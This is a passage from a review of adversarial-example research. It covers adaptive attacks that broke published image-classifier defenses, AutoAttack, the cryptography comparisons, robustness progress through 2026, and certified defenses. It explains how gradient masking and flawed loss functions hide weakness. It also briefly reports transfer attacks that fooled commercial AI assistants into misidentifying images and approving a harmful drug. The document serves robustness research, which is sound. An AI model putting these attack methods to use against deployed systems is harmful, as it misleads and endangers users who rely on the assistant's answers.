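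The strongest network they protected this way had already been through a form of adversarial training and had 42.5% robust accuracy without blending. With blending, it had 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the defense and roughly 57% against one who tried to account for it. Accounting for a defense should usually help an attacker much more than this, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the adaptive attack was flawed.

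The paper described the attack in two different ways, and the code showed that the designers had run PGD several times to completion and then averaged the finished perturbations. If every run has failed, their average is unlikely to succeed. Averaging before each step works better because every step then goes in a useful direction.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore included the blending in the attack. At each of 50 PGD steps, they drew new images, computed the gradient through all 15 blends and used it to adjust the pixels. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, which is 1.4 points above the network without the defense. They thought more repetitions would probably lower accuracy further but did not run them because the blending made each attack computationally intensive. The network was still fairly robust, but nearly all of that robustness came from its earlier training.

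### Asymmetrical adversarial training and the wrong goal

One of the thirteen defenses impressed the attackers. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) trained a separate detector for each class. A cat detector, for example, learns to give high scores to unaltered images of cats and low scores to all other images, including those an attacker has altered to raise their scores. The training is asymmetrical because only the images from other classes are altered.

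Yin and colleagues built two classifiers from these detectors. In the integrated version, an ordinary network chooses a class, and the defense rejects the image if that class's detector gives it a low score. The generative version uses only the detectors. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low.

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to withstand their attacks, and wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The defense was simple and showed no obvious sign of gradient masking. The designers had attacked the detectors individually and then written an adaptive attack on the whole system. When the designers altered images without limit to maximize a detector's score, the images came to look like real members of the detector's class, which is typical of robust networks.

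The mistake was in the loss function, the quantity the attack tries to maximize. Against the generative version, Yin and colleagues maximized the highest score from any detector other than the true class's:

L(x′, y) = maxᵢ≠ᵧ hᵢ(x′)

where hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i. This seems reasonable, since a wrong class needs a high score to win. But it also needs a higher score than the true class, which does not appear in the formula. Suppose the original image shows a cat, the defense rejects scores below 0, and the budget allows two altered images:

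| | Cat detector | Dog detector | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 6 | 5 | 5 | Classified as a cat, so the attack fails |
| Image B | 1 | 2 | 2 | Classified as a dog, so the attack succeeds |

An optimizer that always finds the maximum will choose image A, so the attack will fail even though image B would have succeeded. More steps, more restarts and better gradients would only lead the attacker to image A more reliably. With gradient masking, by contrast, the attacker has a suitable objective but cannot optimize it.

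The attack on the integrated version had a similar fault. Once the ordinary network misclassified the image, the attack tried to raise the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the network now classifies the image as a dog, only the dog detector matters, but the attack might work on raising the truck detector's score instead.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They found it easier to write a consistent loss for one chosen wrong class t at a time. Against the generative version, they first maximized

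hₜ(x′) − maxᵢ≠ₜ hᵢ(x′)

until class t was slightly ahead of all the others, and then raised hₜ(x′) alone to avoid rejection. With "dog" as the target, this gives image A a value of −1 and image B a value of +1, so the attacker now prefers the image that works. Against the integrated version, they used the ordinary network's scores for the first stage. They repeated the attack for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 steps each, and kept the best result.

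At a false-alarm rate of 5%, accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37%, but the defense clearly still provided some robustness. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower these results much further, because doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They also noted that both the defense and their attack were simple, which made an unnoticed mistake less likely. This is reasonable evidence but not a proof, and Yin and colleagues could have offered much the same for their original figures.

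An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two of them. Tramèr and colleagues knew that a loss based on the networks' average probabilities was therefore inconsistent, but they tried it first because it was easy, and it reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%. Consistency matters most when an attack fails, because failure under an inconsistent loss is weak evidence that the defense works.

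### What the designers confirmed

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered them the attack code or the adversarial images. The designers of twelve confirmed that the evaluations were accurate, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues compared this procedure to responsible disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the affected people first and publishes after a reasonable delay. They knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the defenses.

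The designers' replies make these results more reliable than those of some earlier breaks. With adversarial logit pairing, the two sides had different models, and with stochastic activation pruning, the attackers had tested a faulty copy of the defense. In 2020 the attackers mostly used the designers' code and trained networks, and the designers could check the adversarial images for themselves. It is unclear how many of the twelve teams reran the attacks and how many only read the analysis.

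Tramèr and colleagues also checked some details with the designers. The code for Turning a Weakness into a Strength used an unusual form of PGD, which moved pixels by the gradient itself instead of by its sign, and the designers confirmed that this was intentional. The defense counts PGD steps to judge how far an image is from another class, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it would probably have worked better with the standard form.

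The designers of the temporal dependency defense, which was meant to protect speech recognition, had already tried almost the same attack that Tramèr and colleagues later used successfully. Tramèr and colleagues could not determine why the designers' attack had failed, because its code was not public. Their own version made the system produce the attacker's chosen transcript every time. It needed a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

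Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier papers on breaking defenses, including some of their own, were partly responsible for the weak tests. Those papers usually showed only the attack that finally worked, so designers copied it without learning how its inventors had found it. The 2020 paper therefore records the attackers' first guesses, their failed attempts and what they changed after each one.

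### AutoAttack

Other researchers wanted a test that did not depend so much on the skill of the person running it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjustment for each defense:

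- **Auto-PGD with the standard loss.** This version of PGD chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.
- **Auto-PGD with a new loss.** This uses the same search with a loss that a defense cannot weaken by making all its scores larger. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
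- **FAB.** This looks for the smallest change that causes an error, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, and also aims at nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack.** This changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times.

An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, is

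DLR(x, y) = −( zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. (The version that aims at a chosen class uses a slightly different denominator.) If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 5 and 0, the loss is −5/10 = −0.5. If a defense multiplies every score by 100, the loss is −500/1000, which is still −0.5. Under the standard loss, scores that large can make the gradient round to zero, as they did with defensive distillation.

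Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of the 49. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The largest was on MNIST, where one model's reported accuracy was 64.25% and AutoAttack reduced it to 0%. For the remaining deterministic model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the designers' figure, which they had obtained with an attack that needed much more computation. For defenses that used randomness, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

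The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. Several newer defenses with higher reported accuracy turned out to be less robust. The most robust models in the comparison mostly used variations of adversarial training.

The results also show why one attack is not enough. Against a network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.5% with the standard loss but at 0% with the new loss. Against a k-WTA network, FAB failed on every image, the two gradient attacks left accuracy at 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack left it at 20.4%. The four attacks together left it at 18.5%.

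### Whether a tool can replace an attacker

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that AutoAttack was the best automated tool, but argued that no such tool, "no matter how sophisticated", could fully evaluate a defense. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples, such as The Odds are Odd.

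The k-WTA results fit this argument, since AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy and the hand-made attack left 0.16%. The comparison is not exact because the two groups attacked networks with different architectures. Croce and Hein also found that Square Attack alone left only 8.0% when they gave it twice as many queries and ten restarts, so part of the gap came from AutoAttack's limited computation. For ME-Net with adversarial training, AutoAttack did better than the hand-made attack, leaving 26.3% accuracy compared with 32%, though the two groups may not have tested the same trained network.

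Tramèr and colleagues also argued more generally that, for any proposed attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They called this an informal "no-free-lunch theorem". For example, rounding a network's final scores very finely would stop ordinary PGD, but not an attacker who compares the scores of slightly different images. They therefore asked designers not to use the thirteen new attacks as templates, and to treat any test with existing attacks as only a sanity check.

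This argument counts against any fixed list of attacks, even one written by experts. It does not rule out automated attacks, because a program could also examine a defense and choose its attack accordingly. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes such a program, A³, which assembles an attack for each defense from parts of earlier adaptive attacks. In tests on 24 defenses, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest. These results show that a program can adapt to a defense to some extent, but they compare A³ with another tool, not with a skilled attacker. A³ also depends on techniques that people had already invented, a limit that may not apply to the AI agents that researchers later used to write attacks.

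Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. A low score easily shows that a defense is weaker than its designer claimed, but a defense with a high score may still fail against another attack.

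## Why published defenses could be broken in public, compared with ciphers

Three conditions made the public breaks possible. Designers published enough for outsiders to rebuild a defense, they made claims precise enough to be proved wrong, and anyone could check a break by running the model. When one of these conditions was missing, attackers and designers had disputes that nobody could settle. Usable gradients, low computing requirements, the absence of deployed systems and academic credit for attackers made breaks quicker and more frequent, but attackers sometimes succeeded without them. Cryptanalysts depend on much the same conditions, though they attack designs with far larger security margins.

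### A defense that others can run

Only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues attacked them: adversarial training, the LID detector, the input transformations, and random resizing and padding. For the other five, the attackers had to write the missing parts from the papers' descriptions and train the networks themselves.

By 2020 designers had become more open. Tramèr and colleagues obtained code for all thirteen defenses they studied, publicly or on request. The code showed details that are easy to miss in a paper. For example, the defense based on error-correcting codes passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which should return y unchanged but makes the gradients numerically unstable. Its designers had not intended this as protection, and removing the step broke the defense.

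Complete code helped attackers but was not essential, since they also broke defenses they had rebuilt. A rebuilt defense can contain an unnoticed mistake, as did the copy of stochastic activation pruning that misled readers for two years. Cryptographers can rule out such mistakes by checking a rebuilt cipher against test values, which are sample keys and messages with their correct encrypted forms. When the US standards agency NIST opened a competition in 1997 for a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), it required every entry to include test values, so anyone who rewrote the cipher could compare the output bit by bit. A rebuilt defense cannot be checked this way, because two networks trained by the same recipe normally end up with different weights.

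Code also stops working with age. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI agents can break defenses, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected as many working defenses as they could. They searched about 612,000 papers from the previous ten years and found 1,652 that seemed to concern defenses. They narrowed these to 211 that certainly proposed a defense, came with code and differed from one another in substance. They could run the code for only 46 of the 211, or 22%.

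Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code and training a model. Carlini and colleagues stress that this does not make the papers wrong. They also gave up on most defenses after a few hours, so attackers who each spent longer on a single defense could probably get more of them running. Still, a defense that outsiders could easily have tested in the year it appeared may be very hard to test seven years later.

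### A claim precise enough to be wrong

Athalye and colleagues gave an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, this means no attacker can make the model misclassify more than 1,000. An attacker refutes the claim by producing 1,001 misclassified images with no pixel value changed by more than 0.031. If the claim didn't specify the budget and white-box access, the designer could reply that the changes were too large or that no real attacker would have the weights.

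Athalye and colleagues also wrote that a threat model should specify whether the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training method, the training data and the random choices made at test time. If the weights are secret, it should specify whether the attacker may query the model, and whether the answers include scores or only the winning class. They accept that a designer may keep some of this secret, but they think a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the model.

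All thirteen defenses of 2020 expressed the attacker's limit as a norm, so attackers knew what would count as success. Earlier attackers often did not, because AmI and many 2017 detectors were published without a stated limit.

A defense can fail under one threat model and still be of some use under another. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defenses against an attacker who cannot see the weights. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken four of the nine in the white-box setting. The black-box attacker runs the original training images through the defense to get labels and trains a substitute network on them. The attacker then makes adversarial examples against the substitute with six standard methods and submits them to the defense. Mahmood and colleagues measured how many percentage points more accurate each defense was than an undefended network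 under the same attack.

On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defenses gained less than 25 points. Ensemble diversity and k-Winners-Take-All did no better than an undefended network, and often slightly worse. The Odds are Odd, however, gained 31.9 points against the attack that did most damage to the undefended network, even though its detector had caught none of the final white-box examples. Mahmood and colleagues think the detector helped because whenever it rejected an image, the attacker got no label to train the substitute with. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, the defense's average gain was only 2.3 points.

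On one dataset, these results give some support to a claim about attackers who lack the weights. This claim is narrower than the designers' original claim about white-box attackers, which the results do not support. The support for the narrower claim is limited because Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that refine a single image through many queries. They did not describe any of the nine defenses as broken.

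They also argued that adversarial examples differ from cryptology, where a system that is secure against a white-box attacker is also secure against a black-box one. Their reason was that masked gradients can stop white-box attacks while black-box attacks still work. But the principle holds in both fields, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run a black-box attack. A designer who has only seen a few gradient-based attacks fail has not shown that the defense is secure against white-box attackers.

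### A break that anyone can check

Check Point Research's *Cryptographic Attacks* explains that someone who is handed the key to a cipher can easily confirm it by decrypting a message and seeing whether the result makes sense. Adversarial examples are about as easy to check. Anyone who has the model can measure how far each altered image is from the original, run the model and count the wrong answers, regardless of how the attacker found the images. Carlini and colleagues built their benchmark around defenses against adversarial examples partly because attacks on them are easy to check.

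Randomness in a defense makes a break harder to verify. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the generative classifier with random changes, and after a few thousand trials its accuracy on MNIST had fallen below 50%. This drop wasn't enough to show a break, because the model estimates its scores from ten random samples and sometimes misclassifies unaltered images too. When they classified the same unaltered image repeatedly, they found an error rate of 5% to 10%. At 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of an error without any attack. The designers could have fixed this by drawing more samples, which would have slowed the classifier, so Tramèr and colleagues then looked for images that fooled the model reliably.

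Nobody can check a break of a model that they don't have, as the dispute over adversarial logit pairing showed.

Attacks on ciphers are often harder to check than attacks on defenses against adversarial examples. Many academic attacks would take longer than the age of the universe, so nobody can run them. Other cryptographers have to check the mathematics, or try the attack on a smaller version of the cipher.

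### Searching with and without gradients

Gradients made most of the attacks fast, but several defenses were broken without them. SPSA and Square Attack need only the model's scores. In his 2018 keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, the University of Virginia computer scientist David Evans described attacks on malware detectors that also used no gradients. A program made random edits to 500 malicious PDF files, kept the versions that a detector rated less malicious, and edited those again. The program opened each version on an isolated virtual computer to confirm that the file was still malicious. Many files needed only simple edits, and one insertion worked on 162 of the 500.

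Each of these searches needs some sign of progress, usually a score that rises slightly when the input changes in the right direction. An attacker who sees only the final answer can still measure how much the input must change to flip that answer.

Cipher designers try to remove every sign that an attacker's guess is close. With a good cipher, a key that has 127 of its 128 bits right decrypts a message to the same sort of gibberish as a random key. A classifier cannot work like this, because it is useful only if it usually gives similar pictures similar answers. Even the jagged scores of k-Winners-Take-All kept an overall slope that attackers could recover.

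### Cost, users and credit

Most attacks needed little computing power or time. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that in 2024 he broke a defense from a leading security conference in an hour or two. The defense's gradients were exactly zero because the softmax had saturated, the same fault Carlini and Wagner had found in defensive distillation eight years earlier. Computing power was a greater constraint for large models. Few outsiders could have retrained the ImageNet network behind adversarial logit pairing, so critics depended on the weights its designers released.

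As far as they knew, the attackers of 2020 could publish without putting anyone at risk, because no deployed system seemed to rely on the defenses. Attacks on ciphers already in use have met more resistance. In 2012 Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege found serious weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a cipher used in the anti-theft systems of many cars. In 2013 Volkswagen obtained a court order in London that stopped them from publishing, and their paper did not come out until 2015.

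Attackers could also build academic careers on breaking defenses. Evans (2019) told students in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning* that Athalye and colleagues had won a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. This credit goes mainly to papers that break many defenses at once. Carlini and colleagues write that researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defense a contribution, and that published attacks tend to target faults shared by eight, nine, ten or thirteen defenses.

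Researchers may therefore never try to break an ordinary defense. In May 2018, Evans projected more than 1,200 papers on adversarial examples for that year. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analyses had shown to be ineffective. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini said that the papers he had co-authored had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than everyone else's combined. He attributed this mostly to enjoying the work and getting to defenses first. Because so few people attack defenses, the absence of a published break is weak evidence that a defense works.

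### Attacks before adoption: AES and SIKE

The AES competition gave more people a reason to attack ciphers. Fifteen ciphers entered the first round in August 1998, and cryptographers found a weakness in MAGENTA at the conference where its designers presented it. David Wagner, who would later break defensive distillation with Carlini, attacked another entry, FROG, with Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier. All three had helped design Twofish, a rival entry. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and chose Rijndael, designed by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000. It published the standard in November 2001, after the design had faced more than three years of public attack.

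In machine learning, by contrast, reviewers accepted a defense first, and attackers tried to break it afterwards, if at all. In *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini went through the defenses conference by conference and marked those from the 2016 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ICLR 2017 and another 2017 security conference as "broken".

The comparison is a little unfair, because cryptography conferences also publish ciphers that fail later. A defense in a conference paper is more like one of the fifteen AES entries than like AES itself. Machine learning lacked the later stage, in which a body like NIST sets the same rules for every entry and waits several years before anyone relies on the winner. The 2017 NIPS competition had common rules, but its attackers could not query the defenses, and it ended within months.

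Going unbroken for years does not guarantee security either. SIKE, which was based on a scheme from 2011, entered a later NIST competition in 2017, for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In early July 2022 NIST kept it as a candidate for a fourth round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which described an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack combined a theorem from 1997 with extra information that SIKE includes in its public keys. It also took only minutes to break a deliberately small version for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

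SIKE met every condition for a public break. It had an exact specification, public code, a stated security level (at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key) and a cash prize, and anyone could check an attack by running it. Finding the mathematics to break it still took eleven years. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in real web connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so its failure alone would not have exposed those connections. When a defense against adversarial examples has gone a year without a published break, there is much less evidence that it is secure than there was for SIKE in June 2022, before the break.

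### Security margins

Cryptanalysts usually begin by attacking weakened versions of a cipher. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds. When NIST chose it, the best attacks worked on versions with up to seven rounds. Designers can judge how much security margin is left by how many rounds attackers can break, and they can add rounds to a new design if the margin looks small.

In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that needs about 2¹²⁶ steps. Trying every key takes up to 2¹²⁸ steps, so the attack counts as a break by the academic definition. Carlini said in the interview that even an attack with 2¹²⁷ steps would frighten cryptographers and probably make them start considering a replacement. The 2011 attack did not have that effect, and people kept using AES because 2¹²⁶ steps are as far out of reach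 in practice as 2¹²⁸.

Defenses against adversarial examples have almost no margin of this kind. In a 2019 talk, Carlini compared three fields by an attacker's chance of success and credited the comparison to Evans. The last two columns of the table come from Evans's 2018 keynote.

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Broken if it reaches | Threat models | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ | Attackers with unlimited or limited computing power | Required |
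| System security | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ | Attackers' capabilities, motives and rationality | Common |
| Adversarial machine learning | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ | White-box or black-box | "Making progress?" |

A 2⁻¹ (one in two) chance of a successful attack corresponds to a robust accuracy of 50%, roughly what the best CIFAR-10 defenses of the time achieved. In both cryptography and machine learning, the table lists a system as broken only once the attacker's chance of success has doubled. A cipher is still safe to use after that doubling, but a classifier has no robustness left, because the attacker goes from succeeding half the time to succeeding every time.

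Even an unbroken defense offers little protection by the standards of cryptography. Someone who guessed a billion 128-bit keys a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding the right one. Carlini pointed out in the interview that an attacker facing a model with 70% robust accuracy will probably succeed within four tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

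Evans's entry for proofs in cryptography is too strong for ciphers like AES. Carlini explained that AES has proofs that particular known attacks cannot succeed, but no general proof of security. Cryptographers trust it because they spent decades attacking ciphers and repairing the faults they found. Carlini thought researchers might arrive at robust machine learning models in the same way, without anyone being able to explain why the models work. But he expected this to be harder because a model, unlike a cipher, has to be useful before security matters.

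Adding rounds to a cipher makes it slower, while adding protections to a classifier often makes it less accurate and may not make it any harder to attack. Barrage of Random Transforms, one of the nine defenses that Mahmood and colleagues tested, applies a random series of changes to each image before classifying it. Using all ten types of change, it correctly classified only about 48% of CIFAR-10 images that no attacker had altered, and in most of their tests it did worse under attack than a classifier with no defense.

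Progress was also slower for defenses than for ciphers. Carlini (2022) called AES "basically perfect" and complained that, after more than six years, researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. He added that researchers had become very good at evaluating defenses properly when they tried hard.

Experts have disagreed about which period of cryptography the field resembles. Schneier, in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, compared it to cryptanalysis in the 1990s, when so little was known that newcomers had plenty to publish. He also warned that most real attackers would probably exploit ordinary insecure software instead. Carlini considered the same comparison in 2019 and concluded, "We are crypto pre-Shannon".

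Shannon gave cryptographers a mathematical definition of secrecy in 1949, and they have since added others. One that Evans taught students is semantic security, under which intercepting an encrypted message gives an attacker no advantage. Researchers on adversarial examples have no comparable definition of their goal. They want a model to give the right answer for every slightly altered picture, but they have no formula for the right answer, and Evans remarked that anyone who had a way to know it would not need a classifier. Researchers use a norm and a budget instead.

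## 2021 to 2026: what the breaks produced for image classifiers

By the end of 2020, attackers had broken most of the defenses they had seriously examined, and adversarial training was the main exception. Over the next four years, designers raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 66% to 75%, almost entirely by refining adversarial training. Other researchers built defenses with proofs of robustness, but the proofs so far cover only small changes to an image. Leading conferences kept accepting defenses that outsiders then broke, in one case by correcting one line of code.

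### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Because every model faces the same attacks, results from different years are comparable. The research groups of Yair Carmon, Sven Gowal, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, Zekai Wang and ShengYun Peng each set a record at the usual budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then reached 73.71% accuracy, and two months later *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached 75.28%.

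| Year | Designers | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% | Trained on PGD examples |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.5% | Added 500,000 unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.9% | Used larger networks |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.6% | Altered the training images in new ways |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.7% | Added millions of computer-generated images |
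| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.1% | Modified the network's architecture |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% | Used 300 million generated images |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 75.3% | Blocked small variations inside the previous network |

An attacker can fool the 2018 network on 56% of images and the latest one on about 25%. In Carlini's comparison with cryptography, these are success rates of roughly 2⁻¹ and 2⁻², while an attacker's chance of breaking a good cipher is 2⁻¹²⁸.

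The record has not changed since 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench listed at this budget in July 2026. The newest dated from 2024, and the highest score was still 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first instead, but it is also from 2024. The leaderboard includes only submitted models, so a better one may exist.

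### Why adversarial training survived

Most of the broken defenses had interfered with the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples. Adversarial training leaves an ordinary network with usable gradients, so standard attacks work on it as intended. It also trains the network to reduce the loss after a strong attack within a stated budget, which is what the test measures. Years of better attacks lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only about three percentage points.

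That close match between training and test also limits the method, because attackers who step outside the budget usually do well against it.

Every record in the table uses some form of the method. Bartoldson and colleagues attack each training image with ten steps of PGD and train on a loss that balances errors on altered and unaltered images. Most of the progress since 2018 has come from more images and larger networks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so designers now use image generators to make more. The 2024 network trained on 500 million samples, 300 million of them distinct generated images.

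### Why progress slowed

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a small problem was still unsolved after a decade. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. If the generated images were as good as real ones, one of the formulas would be

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the fit determines the other quantities. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. E stays the same however much the designer spends, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

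Computing power would run out long before that. The 2024 network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The researchers estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. This estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and assumes that training methods stay the same. They may not, since some earlier training used computation inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation as Wang and colleagues had for their 2023 network, but trained a network less than a third of the size that scored about a point higher.

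They also checked whether the 90% ceiling came from the networks or from the test. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without the attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of these images. The people got about 64% right on average. If they had also got the other 7,371 right, which nobody tested, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the formula's limit.

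The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their labels said. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the wrong class that the network predicted. An attack on a robust network sometimes has to add features of another animal, and a 32 by 32 pixel picture has little other detail to show the original class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

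Three colleagues are a small sample, and they knew what the study was about. But their result undercuts the assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves an image's true class unchanged. That assumption nearly always held for attacks on the fragile networks of 2017, but for attacks on the best networks of 2024 it failed on roughly 7% of the test set. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from attacked images whose original label is no longer correct.

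### A record that masks gradients

The last step in the table, from 73.7% to 75.3%, is less secure than the ones before it. Amini and colleagues took the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and added an operation at many points inside it, without retraining. For each group of related values, called a channel, they measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The operation replaces any value a that is close to the mean with the mean itself:

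a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and otherwise stays the same.

For example, with μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and α = 0.25, every value from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes 0.5, while 0.56 stays the same. Amini and colleagues reasoned that variations this small carry little information about ordinary images but that attackers can exploit them. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 93.68% to 93.63%.

Within the blocked range the output is flat, so the slope is zero, just as with the rounding defenses of 2018. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients, and they tested for the consequences on a much smaller network:

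| Attack on the small network | Without the operation | With it (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, both losses | 49.1% | 50.4% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 57.4% | 60.3% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Adaptive PGD | 51.6% | 53.6% |

The improvement under Square Attack suggests that masking does not explain the whole benefit. But Square Attack was by far the weakest of these attacks, so the result is little evidence of robustness to a strong one. The adaptive attack penalized changes to the blocked values to steer its search around them. It did not replace the flat operation with a smooth one when computing gradients, as BPDA would, so that is the obvious next test.

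The gain on the record network was only 1.6 points. A slightly better attack could erase it, though the underlying adversarially trained network would presumably keep most of its robustness. Ranking every defense by the same four attacks can lead, even when nobody intends it, to what Uesato and colleagues called obscurity to an attack, where a defense makes the tested attacks fail without being as robust as it appears.

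### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compared the RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers, which papers on robustness seldom do:

| Dataset and budget | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
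| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust model makes about thirteen times as many errors on unmodified images as the best classifier. This comparison overstates the effect of robustness, because the best classifier has a different design. Ordinary networks of the same family as the robust one score 95% to 96%, so robustness itself lowers accuracy by closer to two percentage points. That gap has narrowed since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' robust model lost about eight points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the gap is still very large.

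Little of this robustness seems to have reached the systems people use. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked commercial assistants that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Without access to the models' weights, they ran plain PGD against public networks that match images with text, then sent the altered images to the assistants. In hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake one person for another or overlook forbidden content, they succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. In another test, an assistant mistook a drug that causes birth defects for a different product and approved it as safe in pregnancy.

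These attacks weaken the old objection that small pixel changes don't matter in practice, because a user who sees an ordinary photograph has no reason to suspect that the assistant is describing something else. They did not break a defense, since they refuted no published claim of robustness.

### Defenses with a proof

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, so new attacks within that limit cannot break it. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a firm theoretical basis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns any classifier into a smoothed one. To classify an image, the defender makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy,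 and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often.

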